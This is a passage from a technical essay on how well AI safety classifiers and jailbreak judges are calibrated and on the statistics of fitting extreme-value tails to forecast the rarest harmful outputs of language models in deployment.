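Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards, but by at most 3.3 points. Contextual calibration made seven of them worse on replies, although it slightly improved five of the six guards that accept prompts when tested on prompts. Using labels from the same source as the test data seems to matter more than the choice of method. For Llama Guard 3 on one set of replies, a temperature chosen on an unrelated benchmark raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one chosen on 100 examples from the same collection as the test lowered it to 8.6%.

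### Newer guards and judges

More recent guards are not clearly better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen guards on seven benchmarks. Average ECE ranged from 8.8% for their own LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for a small Granite Guardian model. Llama Guard 4 averaged 12.7%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3. ECE measurements are also rather unstable. On replies from the BeaverTails benchmark, Lek and colleagues found an ECE of 12.7% for WildGuard, while Liu and colleagues had found 23.2%. That difference is larger than any improvement from temperature scaling in the table above.

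Lek and colleagues also report the average log loss, which is more sensitive to extreme scores. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. A guard that always answered 0.5 would get 0.69. Llama Guard 3 got 0.47 and Llama Guard 4 got 1.69. Llama Guard 4 labels most texts correctly, so its loss must come largely from mistakes made with extreme confidence. Its Brier score of about 0.13 suggests that roughly one verdict in eight was confidently wrong. If so, the average loss on each mistake was about 13, which corresponds to a logit of 13 on the wrong side of zero. In the worked example with 1,000 outputs, the highest logit among 100,000 outputs was forecast to be only 3. These averages don't separate false alarms from missed harm, so they don't show how many of the extreme mistakes would be in the upper tail.

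Lek and colleagues also counted wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which comes closer to measuring errors at the top of the range. Qwen3Guard, the guard that ranked texts best, made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard. But the count again combines the two kinds of mistake, and it is reported as a share of all texts rather than of those scored above 0.9.

Tests that use only harmless texts isolate false alarms. One benchmark contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, and the small Granite Guardian flagged 72%. In another set of 339 harmless prompts containing suspicious trigger words, WildGuard flagged only five, but one of those with 99.4% confidence. In a small test, one such text could be the highest point in the tail fit.

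Some guards achieve a low ECE. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports 4.3% for ResponseGuard, which screens text and images, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. The guard was still wrong on 5.5% of the half of cases on which it was most confident. A training method in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but left it at 23% to 29% on BeaverTails. *CorrectGuard* (2026) adds a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. This model ranked verdicts well on benchmarks it had not seen in training, but its best average ECE on them was 20.6%.

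The published figures on judges mostly concern verdicts, not scores. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A dedicated HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general language models, prompted to act as judges, generally flagged fewer harmless replies but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. High scores can also be badly wrong. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that one prompted judge gave an average of 4.66, near the top of its scale, to replies that merely repeated the prompt. The StrongREJECT judge, which is instructed to treat irrelevant replies as refusals, gave such replies 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

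### Past the last labelled text

With enough labels, a researcher can recalibrate a score by fitting an increasing curve that maps raw scores to observed rates of harm. The common methods for fitting this curve differ most at scores with few or no labels.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single parameter, T. A logit of 0 stays at 0, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, and no temperature could have turned Perspective's score of 0.7 into 0.2. In the worked example, a temperature of 2 would lower the forecast for 100,000 outputs from 0.95 to 0.82 but leave the expected number of outputs scoring above 0.5 at 32.

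Platt scaling is an ordinary logistic regression of the labels on the classifier's output. It has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, so it can move the midpoint. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) applies it to scores between 0 and 1, but researchers can also apply it to logits. Isotonic regression assumes only that the rate of harm never falls as the score rises, and usually produces a curve made of flat steps.

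Suppose no texts scoring above 0.8 have been labelled, and the observed rate of harm is 5% at a score of 0.5 and 25% at 0.8. All the curves below pass through these two points.

| Raw score | Platt scaling on logits | Platt scaling on scores | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

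The labelled texts don't show which of these columns is right, yet an output with a score of 0.99 is almost certainly harmful in the first and probably harmless in the last. Platt scaling on logits keeps rising towards 1 because of its formula, while on raw scores it can't go above 0.53 in this example, because no raw score exceeds 1. Isotonic regression, as usually applied, gives every output beyond the labelled range the last observed rate, which leaves no tail to fit. If the few highest-scoring labelled texts all happen to be harmful, that rate is exactly 1, whose logit is infinite.

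Berlin (2026) addressed the same problem in security software in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*. Berlin replaced the flat end of the isotonic curve with a straight line through the curve's last two points, and warned that the added points are "not new statistical evidence". The upper rows of both Platt columns are not new evidence either.

None of these methods changes which of two outputs scores higher, except by creating ties, and none can separate texts with the same score but different risks. In tests of judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that hard and easy items with the same raw score could have different accuracy. Versions of Platt scaling that accounted for difficulty reduced this gap but did not remove it. An average curve can also look right because errors cancel. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that this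 can happen when judges' scores are too high in one domain and too low in another.

### When harm becomes rarer

Even if a developer has enough labels to calibrate the whole range, the calibration applies only to populations with a similar base rate, and harm is much more common in benchmarks than in deployment. In the set of 596 replies on which 83.5% of the HarmBench classifier's flags were correct, 270 (45%) were harmful. One of the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used is exactly half harmful.

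Bayes' rule shows how to adjust a score for a different base rate. Let π be the base rate, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the densities of the score s among harmful and harmless texts. The odds that a text with score s is harmful are

P(harmful | s) / P(harmless | s) = [π / (1 − π)] · [f₁(s) / f₀(s)].

If the base rate changes to π′ while both densities stay the same, only the first factor changes:

new odds = old odds · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

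If a score of 0.9 is calibrated at a base rate of 10%, it means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds at that base rate are 1/9, so the score multiplies the odds by 81. At a base rate of 0.01%, the prior odds are 1/9,999, and the same score gives odds of 81/9,999, or 0.0081, which is a probability of about 0.8%. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other scores.

| Score calibrated at a base rate of 10% | Probability of harm at 1% | Probability of harm at 0.01% |
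|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 8.2% |
| 0.999 | 98.9% | 47% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 90% |

A base rate of 10% is realistic for a classifier of online comments. Using Perspective and human labels, Wu and Resnick estimated that 7.8% of comments on news topics were toxic on Reddit in 2022, 9.4% on Twitter and 12.9% on YouTube. Guard models may need a larger correction. Lek and colleagues convert their guard's output to a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If that probability were calibrated at a base rate of 50%, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a 0.09% chance of harm at a base rate of 0.01%.

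If the base rate of harmful outputs is 0.01% instead of 10%, correcting the scores subtracts 7.0 from every logit. A constant shift doesn't change the shape of the tail, so the forecast of raw scores stays the same, but an output with a given score is less likely to be harmful. In the worked example, one output in 100,000 is forecast to score above 0.95. If the classifier was calibrated at a base rate of 10% and the true rate is 0.01%, an output that scores 0.95 has only about a 2% chance of being harmful. An output would have to score 0.9991, rather than 0.5, to be as likely harmful as not.

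The correction depends on f₁ and f₀ staying the same, which Wu and Resnick call stable class-conditional densities. That assumption is reasonable when the label shapes the text, as when shoppers who already like or dislike a product write a review. In other settings, the calibration curve may stay the same instead, so even after the base rate changed, a score of 0.9 would still mean a 90% chance that the item is positive. In Wu and Resnick's simulations of both cases, a classifier that separated the two classes well gave tolerable estimates even under the wrong assumption, such as 53% when the true share of positive items was 60%. With a weak classifier, assuming stable densities when the calibration curve was stable instead gave an estimate of 98% when the true share was 33%.

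For a language model, whether the correction holds depends on why harm became rarer. If fewer users ask for harmful things, the remaining harmful replies may look much as before, and the correction is plausible. If the developer has trained away the model's most blatant failures, the remaining harmful replies are probably subtler and score lower. A reply scoring 0.9 would then have even less than a 0.8% chance of being harmful, and a larger share of harmful replies would have low scores.

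The correction also requires the new base rate, which is close to what the forecaster set out to learn. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) discusses methods that work without individual labels, including ones that estimate the share of positive cases in a new population. One such method, which Wu and Resnick describe, fits a mixture of f₁ and f₀ to the new scores. When only one text in 10,000 is harmful, a small error in f₀ can be larger than the contribution of all the harmful texts. Berlin avoids needing the base rate by calibrating a score to its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that score at least as high. The calibrated score keeps its meaning as long as the harmless texts stay the same, but it is no longer a probability of harm.

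### Calibration in the tail

Weather forecasters also need to know whether forecasts that are right on average are right about extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as rainfall. The usual check is whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecasts' percentiles, with a tenth of them in the top tenth, for example. Allen and colleagues show that a forecaster can pass this check and still be wrong about the tail. In one of their examples, the forecaster's distribution is randomly too high or too low, and the two errors cancel over the full range but not above a high threshold. They also cite an earlier result that no proper scoring rule, a class of accuracy measures that includes the Brier score, can reliably detect a forecast with the wrong tail.

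Tail calibration makes two demands as a threshold t rises towards the upper limit of the outcomes. The first concerns how often extremes occur:

(share of outcomes above t) / (average forecast probability of exceeding t) → 1.

The second condition concerns severity. The amounts by which outcomes exceed t must fall evenly across the percentiles that the forecasts gave for such excesses. Allen and colleagues prove that the first condition is enough for a single fixed forecast, such as one Gumbel-tail line.

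In the worked example, the line forecasts that 32 of 100,000 outputs will score above a logit of 0, which is a score of 0.5, and that one will score above 3.0. Suppose a researcher then scores 100,000 new outputs and finds 30 above 0 and 9 above 3.0. The ratios of observed to forecast counts are 0.94 and 9, so the forecast is about right for the lower threshold but far too low for the higher one. This test needs no human labels, but it can't show whether any of the high-scoring outputs are harmful because it only compares forecast scores with observed scores.

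The first condition can be used to test the classifier if it is adapted to yes-or-no labels. Among outputs that score above t, the number that people judge harmful divided by the sum of the scores should approach 1 as t rises. For the 100 outputs that scored near 0.95, of which 30 were harmful, the ratio is 30/95, or 0.32. The ratio includes only outputs above t, so the rest of the million outputs don't dilute this error as they do in the ECE. The ratio should also be near 1 within each kind of harm or prompt, because false alarms about fiction could offset missed instructions for fraud in the overall ratio. The severity condition can't be adapted to yes-or-no labels, so testing it would require people to rate how bad each harmful output is.

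None of the guard-model studies above reports such a ratio at rising thresholds. Calculating one would require labeling many of the highest-scoring outputs, and fewer outputs remain at each higher threshold. If the ratio showed poor calibration, researchers would have no ready way to correct it. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no methods yet existed for recalibrating the tail of a forecast, largely because forecasters had lacked the tools to evaluate whether recalibration worked.

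## What happens to a tail fit when scores pile up near 1?

The sigmoid function crowds scores together near 1, whether or not the classifier is well calibrated. Its slope at a score of s is s(1 − s), so a small rise in the logit raises the score by s(1 − s) times as much. That factor is 1/4 at a logit of 0 and about 1/400 at a logit of 6. All logits above 5 map to scores between 0.9933 and 1.

The football rant, the fictional murder threat and the quoted argument from Zhou's study all lie in this region. Their Detoxify scores differ by at most 0.0027, but their logits differ by up to 0.81. In the worked example, moving the highest logit by half a unit moved the forecast by about one unit, so a gap of 0.81 can change a tail fit substantially.

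Extrapolating raw scores this close to 1 can also produce forecasts above 1, which are impossible. Suppose the tenth-highest of 1,000 outputs scores 0.95 and the highest scores 0.998. A straight line through these two points, extended to 100,000 outputs, gives a score of 1.09. The same calculation with logits gives a logit of 12.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.999997 and so stays below 1.

### Heavy at one threshold, bounded at another

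Zhou fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, which allows for an upper limit, to the raw scores of 30,000 outputs from each of four language models. For the top 5% of each model's scores, the tail index was between 0.91 and 1.21, which means a heavy tail with no upper limit, even though scores cannot exceed 1. For the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's scores, it was −1.01, which means a tail that stops abruptly. Zhou then converted the scores to logits and fitted the top 1% again.

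| Language model | Tail index, raw scores, top 5% | p-value | Tail index, logits, top 1% (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | 0.080 | −0.004 (−0.134 to 0.110) | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | 0.020 | −0.055 (−0.229 to 0.047) | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | 0.004 | −0.099 (−0.217 to −0.013) | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | 0.002 | −0.179 (−0.273 to −0.088) | 0.25 |

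The p-values come from the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far the observations are from the fitted curve. A value below 0.05 counts as a misfit, so three of the four raw fits failed and all four logit fits passed. The raw and logit fits in the table differ in threshold as well as scale, and a misfit is harder to detect in the 300 outputs of the top 1% than in the 1,500 of the top 5%. For Mistral-Nemo, though, Zhou also compared the two scales at the same threshold. The fit to the top 1% of raw scores failed the test, and the fit to the logits of the same outputs passed.

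Zhou attributes both raw results to the upper limit. The limit explains the −1.01 well, but scores piling up near 1 should lower the tail index, not raise it to 0.9 or 1.2. The heavy-tailed estimates more likely come from the bottom of the sigmoid. Most of the outputs were harmless. In a pilot run, Qwen's scores averaged 0.0027, and even the top tenth averaged 0.02. The threshold for the top 5% was therefore very low. In that region the sigmoid is almost an exponential function, s ≈ e^z, so equal steps in the logit multiply the score by equal factors, and an exponential tail in the logits becomes a heavy tail in the scores.

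An approximation that Wadsworth and colleagues use makes this more exact. Let S(s) be the share of outputs above the score s, and f(s) the density of outputs at s. The tail index that a fit will find near s is roughly the derivative of S(s)/f(s). If the logits have an exponential tail with scale σ, then

S(s)/f(s) = σ·s(1 − s), and the tail index near s ≈ σ(1 − 2s).

With σ = 1, the tail index is 0.98 at a score of 0.01, zero at 0.5 and −0.98 at 0.99. The same outputs can therefore appear to have a heavy, exponential or bounded tail, depending on the fitting threshold. A generalized Pareto curve has a single tail index and can't match this change, which is probably why the raw fits failed. It would also forecast impossible scores. With a threshold of 0.01, a scale of 0.01 and a tail index of 1, it would put one exceedance in 1,000 above a score of 10, although scores can't exceed 1.

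### Why the estimate goes to −1

Mistral-Nemo's highest scores became denser towards 1 instead of thinning out. Of the top-scoring 1% of its outputs, 9% scored above 0.95 and 5% scored between 0.9 and 0.95.

Zhou explains the result with a proposition about an idealized case in which a share ε of all outputs scores exactly at the upper limit B. If a share S(u) of the outputs exceeds the fitting threshold u, the outputs at the limit make up ε/S(u) of the exceedances. For example, if one output in 1,000 scores exactly 1, such outputs make up 10% of the top 1%, half of the top 0.2% and all of the top 0.1%. Raising the threshold normally makes the generalized Pareto distribution a better approximation, but here it also increases the share of exceedances at the limit, and according to the proposition the estimated index tends to −1.

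This happens because the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that gives the observed data the highest probability density. In the extreme case, every exceedance lies at the same distance d above the threshold. The best exponential curve has a density of 0.37/d at that point, the best curve with ξ = −0.5 has 0.5/d, and the best with ξ = −1 has 1/d. A generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = −1 is a uniform distribution, flat from the threshold to its upper limit, so it can end where the observations are. With ten such observations, the uniform distribution's likelihood is about 22,000 times that of the best exponential curve.

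The method breaks down when the tail index is below −1, because the density then rises to infinity at the upper limit. As the fitted limit moves down towards the highest observation, the density at that observation grows without bound, and so does the likelihood of the whole sample, whatever the other observations are. *Exponentiated Generalized Pareto Distribution* (2017) derives this for every tail index below −1, and *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) gives the same warning for several related models. Since no best estimate exists below −1, a search that heads in that direction tends to end near the boundary. Zhou's estimate of −1.01 is just past the boundary, so it may reflect where the software stopped more than Mistral-Nemo's outputs.

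The uncertainty of such an estimate is also hard to quantify. The usual standard error, (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, is zero when the tail index ξ is −1, which would mean perfect certainty. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* notes that the theory behind this formula holds only when ξ is above −1/2. Zhou instead refitted the curve to resampled data and got an interval from −1.20 to −0.75. Nearly half of that interval is below −1, where the likelihood has no maximum.

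A fit with ξ = −1 also has its upper limit at the highest score in the test. It therefore makes the strange prediction that no output in deployment will score higher, even if the model produces a billion more.

Zhou argues that Detoxify's scores, which don't tie at exactly 1, have the same effect as ties when enough of them lie very close to 1. Mistral-Nemo's scores are consistent with this.

### How far the logit repaired the fit

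Zhou concludes that the true tails are light after conversion to logits, with an index of about zero. This is a fair summary for Qwen and Llama-3.2-3B. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, the 95% intervals lie entirely below zero, which suggests that the logits also have an upper limit. The difference between an index of −0.18 and zero can matter for forecasts. In the worked example, changing ξ from 0 to −0.2 lowered the forecast for 100,000 outputs from 0.95 to 0.56. However, Zhou's estimates also shift with the fitting threshold, so the estimates for these two models are limited evidence on their own. Zhou claims only that the logit made the distribution fit in this setting, not that it is the best transformation.

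A curve can also pass a goodness-of-fit test and still forecast badly, because the test covers only the outputs the forecaster already has. Schwarzer and Niekum checked forecasts against larger samples that the fit had not used and worked out where the errors come from.

### Three sources of error in the straight line

Their analysis applies to the Gumbel-tail line. Define the depth of a score as the natural logarithm of its rarity, so that a score exceeded by one output in 1,000 has a depth of 6.9. Let q(y) be the score at depth y. Its slope, q′(y), is the amount by which the score rises when outputs become 2.7 times rarer. For an exponential tail, the slope is σ at every depth. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, for a test of M outputs,

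forecast − highest deployment score ≈ T + C − G,

where T is the rank term, C the curvature term and G the occupancy term. They express all three in units of the slope at depth log M, which is about the depth of the highest score in the test.

The rank term combines random noise with the overshoot described earlier, which occurs even when the tail is perfectly exponential. With ten fitted points, this overshoot averages 0.79 units when the deployment is ten times the size of the test, 1.5 units at a hundred times and 2.3 units at a thousand times. The worked example extrapolates a hundredfold with σ = 0.87, so its forecast would overshoot the actual maximum by about 1.3 logits on average. Estimating the rarity of the top scores differently can remove this average error, but not the scatter around it.

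The curvature term C measures how the tail bends near the highest fitted score. In a tail lighter than exponential, scores rise more and more slowly with depth, so a straight line overshoots and C is positive. In a heavier tail, scores rise faster and faster, so the line undershoots and C is negative.

The occupancy term accounts for a rare kind of input that is missing from the test but present in deployment. It is never negative, and since it is subtracted, it always pushes the forecast down relative to the truth. If the rare kind makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that a test of M misses it and a deployment of N includes it is

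(1 − ε)^M · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

For the password attacks described earlier, with ε = 0.0032, M = 44 and N = 891, this comes to about 82%.

The formula also leaves a remainder, which shrinks as the test grows if the tail is exponential or lognormal. If the tail has an upper limit, the remainder stays about as large as the rank term, so the division into three terms works poorly.

### Detoxify scores on real conversations

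Schwarzer and Niekum estimated these terms on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with a chatbot. They transformed the Detoxify score p of each of 602,365 English conversations into −log(−log p), as Jones and colleagues do with elicitation probabilities. They repeatedly drew 5,000 scores at random to simulate a test and 50,000 to simulate a deployment, fitted a line to the ten highest test scores, and compared its forecast with the highest deployment score.

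On average, the forecast was too high by 2.46 times the local slope. With the worked example's slope of 0.87 logits, this would be an overshoot of 2.1 logits, and the forecast maximum would be 0.993 when the true one was 0.94.

The rank term explains 0.79 of the 2.46 units. Schwarzer and Niekum estimated the curvature term from the scores around the depth of the highest fitted one, which left a residual of 7.80, so the curvature term must have been about −6.1. The bend near the fitted points therefore implied that the line would be far too low, but it was too high. They suggest that the scores flatten sharply just beyond the fitted points as they approach an upper limit. The ten highest of 5,000 scores cover rarities from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, while the highest of 50,000 is typically a 1-in-50,000 event. If the scores reach the limit somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000, the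 line continues straight past it. They call this reverse occupancy, because the test misses a flattening of the tail instead of a rare group of high scores.

To see whether an upper limit would produce such a residual, they repeated the calculation with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and got a residual of 5.65. The residual was within 0.05 of zero for three kinds of unbounded light tail and about −0.7 for a heavy tail. Detoxify's residual therefore has the same sign and roughly the same size as the residual for a bounded tail.

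That match is weaker evidence than it looks. For the evenly spread numbers, the curvature term was +5.86, the opposite sign to Detoxify's, and the three parts add up to an overshoot of 12.3 units, five times Detoxify's. The split between curvature and residual is also unstable. When Schwarzer and Niekum scored the same conversations by reply length, a narrow estimation window gave a curvature of −4.71 and a residual of +5.75, while a wide one gave +2.48 and −1.55, though the total hardly changed. For Detoxify, too, much of the 7.80 may only offset a poor curvature estimate.

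The total of 2.46 is better supported, but it depends on how the sampling is done. Drawing the scores without replacement lowered it to 1.60. The overshoot was 1.09 units for tests of 1,000 and 0.95 for tests of 25,000, with the deployment still ten times the size of the test. All of these figures exceed the 0.79 that the rank term explains, though 1.09 and 0.95 do so only slightly. Schwarzer and Niekum think the results vary too much for this check to confirm an upper limit.

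### Putting the two studies together

Zhou found that stretching the top of the scale restores an exponential tail. Schwarzer and Niekum had in effect already applied this repair, and the tail still seemed to be bounded. As described earlier, the two transformations almost coincide near 1, and both turn a score of 0.99 into 4.60. They differ greatly for low scores, but the ten highest of 5,000 scores were probably close to 1, since about a fifth of the English WildChat conversations carried a toxicity or moderation flag.

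The studies also looked at different depths of the tail. Zhou's fits used the top 1% of 30,000 outputs, and nine-tenths of those are no rarer than 1 in 1,000. The WildChat forecasts were for the 1-in-50,000 score. A tail can be close to exponential over the shallower range and flatten further out, where a goodness-of-fit test has few observations. The slightly negative indices for two of Zhou's models are consistent with the WildChat overshoot. I think the most plausible reading of both data sets is that the logit removes the limit at 1 and often leaves a softer limit higher up, although neither study measures that second limit precisely.

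### A limit of the classifier or of the text?

Some limits must come from the classifier. Its final layer takes a weighted sum of a list of numbers, and many common designs keep those numbers within a fixed range, so the logit has a maximum. Training also raises the logit very slowly long before it reaches that maximum. With the usual loss function, a toxic example pushes its own logit up in proportion to 1 − s, which is 0.5 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.002 at 0.998. Labelling errors also limit the score. If annotators mark 0.2% of blatantly toxic comments as harmless, the score that minimizes the loss on such comments is 0.998, a logit of 6.2, however toxic they are.

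The outputs themselves can also have limits. Replies have a maximum length, developers train models to avoid abuse, and a given set of prompts can provoke only a limited degree of abuse. The WildChat results include an example that doesn't involve a classifier. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the longest reply, the line overshot by 1.85 units, and the distribution of lengths also looked bounded.

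Zhou's results are weak evidence that the classifier is at least partly responsible. Mistral-Nemo was the most toxic of the four models, with a mean score 2.3 to 2.8 times those of the others, and it also had the most negative tail index on the logit scale. A fixed ceiling in Detoxify would have this effect, because the most toxic model's scores would reach it most often. But Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average toxicity, overall and in the top tenth, and their tail index estimates were −0.004 and −0.099. With intervals this wide, four models are too few to tell whether the classifier contributes.

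A direct test would be to score texts, written or collected by people, that are clearly worse than any of the model's outputs. If these scored well above the apparent limit, the limit would come from the model's outputs, and if they stopped at the same place, it would come from the classifier. This matters to a forecaster because a limit in the outputs means that deployment won't produce anything much worse than the test did, while a limit in the classifier means only that the scores won't show when outputs get worse.

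The logit removes the scores' upper bound at 1 by sending 1 to infinity. If the logits also have an upper bound, squaring them only moves it, for example from 8 to 64. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that raising a positive quantity to a power leaves its limiting tail index unchanged when that index is zero or negative. The index estimated from a finite sample can still change, as it did for their wave data. To send this second bound to infinity, a forecaster would have to guess where it is, and the forecast would then depend on that guess.

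### What the logit cannot restore

Converting a score to a logit can't restore precision the score has already lost. A score rounded to 0.99 could have been anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so its logit could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. A score rounded to 1 has an infinite logit. Programmers often replace the 1 with a number just below it, but that number then determines the highest point in the tail fit. Using 0.999999 gives a logit of 13.8, while 0.999999999 gives 20.7.

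Rounding can also happen inside the computer. Many language models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which has no values between 0.9961 and 1. In that format, all three of Zhou's texts would receive the same score, 0.9961.

Researchers can avoid these losses by saving the classifier's logits before the sigmoid, at sufficient precision. Anyone who runs Detoxify on their own machine can do this, but users of a hosted service that returns only scores cannot. Saving logits also doesn't help with judges that choose from a few fixed grades.

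Saved logits still can't separate texts that the classifier never learned to tell apart. Detoxify learned its toxicity score from a yes-or-no label, so its training didn't reward scoring the murder threat far above the football rant. Their logits differ by 0.11, and the quoted argument still scores higher than both.

Removing a score's ceiling doesn't necessarily make its tail easier to fit. Zhou rescored the same outputs by how improbable their words were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds. The highest-scoring outputs included stray code, boilerplate and a leftover end marker, so the tail was a mixture of different kinds of text, which a logit transform would not have fixed.

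### Too high a score is not a safety margin

Schwarzer and Niekum reject the view that an error is harmless, or even welcome, if it makes forecasts too high. They call the overshoot "not a reliable margin" because its size depends on the number of fitted points, how far the forecast extrapolates and the shape of the tail. They prefer an accurate forecast to which the user deliberately adds a margin.

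The direction of the error also varies. Another experiment, using only WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. On prompts from the same collection, the same method had forecast Detoxify scores that were too high.

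A ceiling can also make a poor forecast look accurate, so small errors near one are weak evidence that a method can extrapolate. In a harder version of their password game, the riskiest prompt almost always got the password out of some of the untrained models. For the smallest of these, with 0.6 billion parameters, always predicting a probability of 1 would have given a mean squared error of only 0.017, measured in powers of ten. The same forecast had an error of 195.6 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the prompts were less successful.

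With classifier scores, an overshoot also doesn't show whether the forecast of harm is too high. Suppose a classifier can't return a logit above 8, and the line forecasts 12.7. These logits correspond to raw scores of 0.9997 and 0.999997, so the error is large in logits but negligible in raw scores. Now suppose the worst output in the test was a string of insults with a logit of 8, and the worst in deployment is a detailed call to murder someone, which also has a logit of 8. The forecast was too high for the score, but it didn't indicate that the worst output in deployment would be so much more harmful.

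## Where should the thresholds be set?

The forecaster fits the tail to outputs that score above the fitting threshold (a logit of −3.0 in the worked example) and counts outputs as harmful if they score above the decision threshold (a score of 0.5 in the example). Moving the fitting threshold changes the fitted line, and therefore every forecast made from it. The same line can be used with different decision thresholds. In the example, it forecasts 32 outputs in 100,000 above a score of 0.5, 12 above 0.7, six above 0.8 and two or three above 0.9.

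### Fitting too low or too high

The generalized Pareto distribution describes the exceedances better as the fitting threshold rises. If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary outputs that follow a different curve, and collecting more outputs above the same threshold doesn't remove this bias. If the threshold is too high, few exceedances remain and the estimate is noisy.

Suppose the logits of 30,000 outputs follow a normal distribution. The fitted tail index approaches zero as the threshold rises, but so slowly that it tends to be negative at any practical threshold. The table shows the approximate fitted index, calculated using the approximation from the previous section, and its standard error.

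| Outputs in the fit | Exceedances | Tail index found (limit: 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1,500 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Top 1% | 300 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Top 0.1% | 30 | −0.08 | 0.17 |

A fit to the top 5% would give strong evidence for an upper limit that doesn't exist. A fit to the top 0.1% has less than half as much bias, but its standard error is twice its bias. The fit to the top 1% has the smallest combined error here. With real scores, the forecaster doesn't know the true distribution, so they can't calculate the bias.

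The usual remedy is to refit the curve at many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate stays about the same. This catches erratic estimates and large biases, but it could easily miss a slow drift like the one in the table, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

### A difference that disappeared

Zhou tested whether the tail index can distinguish language models that otherwise look equally toxic, and set the criteria before the main runs. Two models were comparable only if their mean logits differed by at most 0.10 and the mean logits of their worst tenths differed by at most 0.20. Each model also needed at least 500 exceedances, a curve that passed the goodness-of-fit test, and a tail index that changed by less than 0.05 when the fitting threshold moved two percentiles up or down. Two tail indices counted as different only if they were more than 0.10 apart and their 95% intervals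 didn't overlap.

Tail estimates from a small sample can be misleading. In a pilot run, Zhou ran 2,000 prompts through Qwen2.5-3B, with and without random noise added to the numbers that represent the words inside the model. The top 5% of raw scores, 100 outputs in each condition, gave a tail index of 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it. That difference of 0.28 shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts, even though every curve in the pilot had passed the goodness-of-fit test.

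The standard error formula could have been used beforehand to show that the difference between two estimates of this size, each from 100 exceedances, has a standard error of about 0.26. A difference of 0.28 could therefore easily arise by chance. The pilot's 95% intervals also overlapped widely, so a careful reader should have been cautious even without a rule about sample size.

### How many exceedances a comparison needs

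The same formula gives the sample size for a comparison. With n exceedances, each estimate has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√n, so the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of (1 + ξ)·√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of observing that, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

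n = 2 · 2.80² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

When ξ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models requires about 1,570 exceedances per model. That is 31,400 outputs per model if the fit uses the top 5%, and 157,000 if it uses the top 1%. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires four times as many.

These numbers are minimums, because Zhou's rules are stricter than the test in the derivation. On simulated data, a true difference of 0.15 passed the last two rules 90% of the time with 1,500 exceedances, but a true difference of 0.10 passed at most about 46% of the time, however large the sample. This is because the rules reject estimates below 0.10, and roughly half of the estimates fall below 0.10 when that is the true difference.

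### One pass in thirty comparisons

Zhou converted the scores to logits, which repaired the fits, and then compared all six pairs of the four models at five fitting thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. Only one of the 30 comparisons, between Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B at the 97th percentile, passed every rule except the one about stability. The two models differed by 0.139, and their intervals didn't overlap. A researcher who reported only that threshold could have published a positive result.

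Qwen's tail index failed the stability rule. Zhou writes that the index at both the 95th and 99th percentiles differed by more than 0.05 from its value at the 97th. The published estimates don't support this for the 99th percentile, where the index was −0.004, compared with 0.008 at the 97th, a difference of only 0.012. The 95th percentile must have caused the rejection, since one failure is enough under the rule.

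In a wider scan, from the 70th percentile to the 98.5th, the standard deviation of each model's tail index across thresholds was between 0.11 and 0.19, more than the difference of 0.10 that Zhou was looking for. Some of that spread is bias from the lowest thresholds, where the fit includes nearly a third of all outputs, so the standard deviation overstates the noise among high thresholds.

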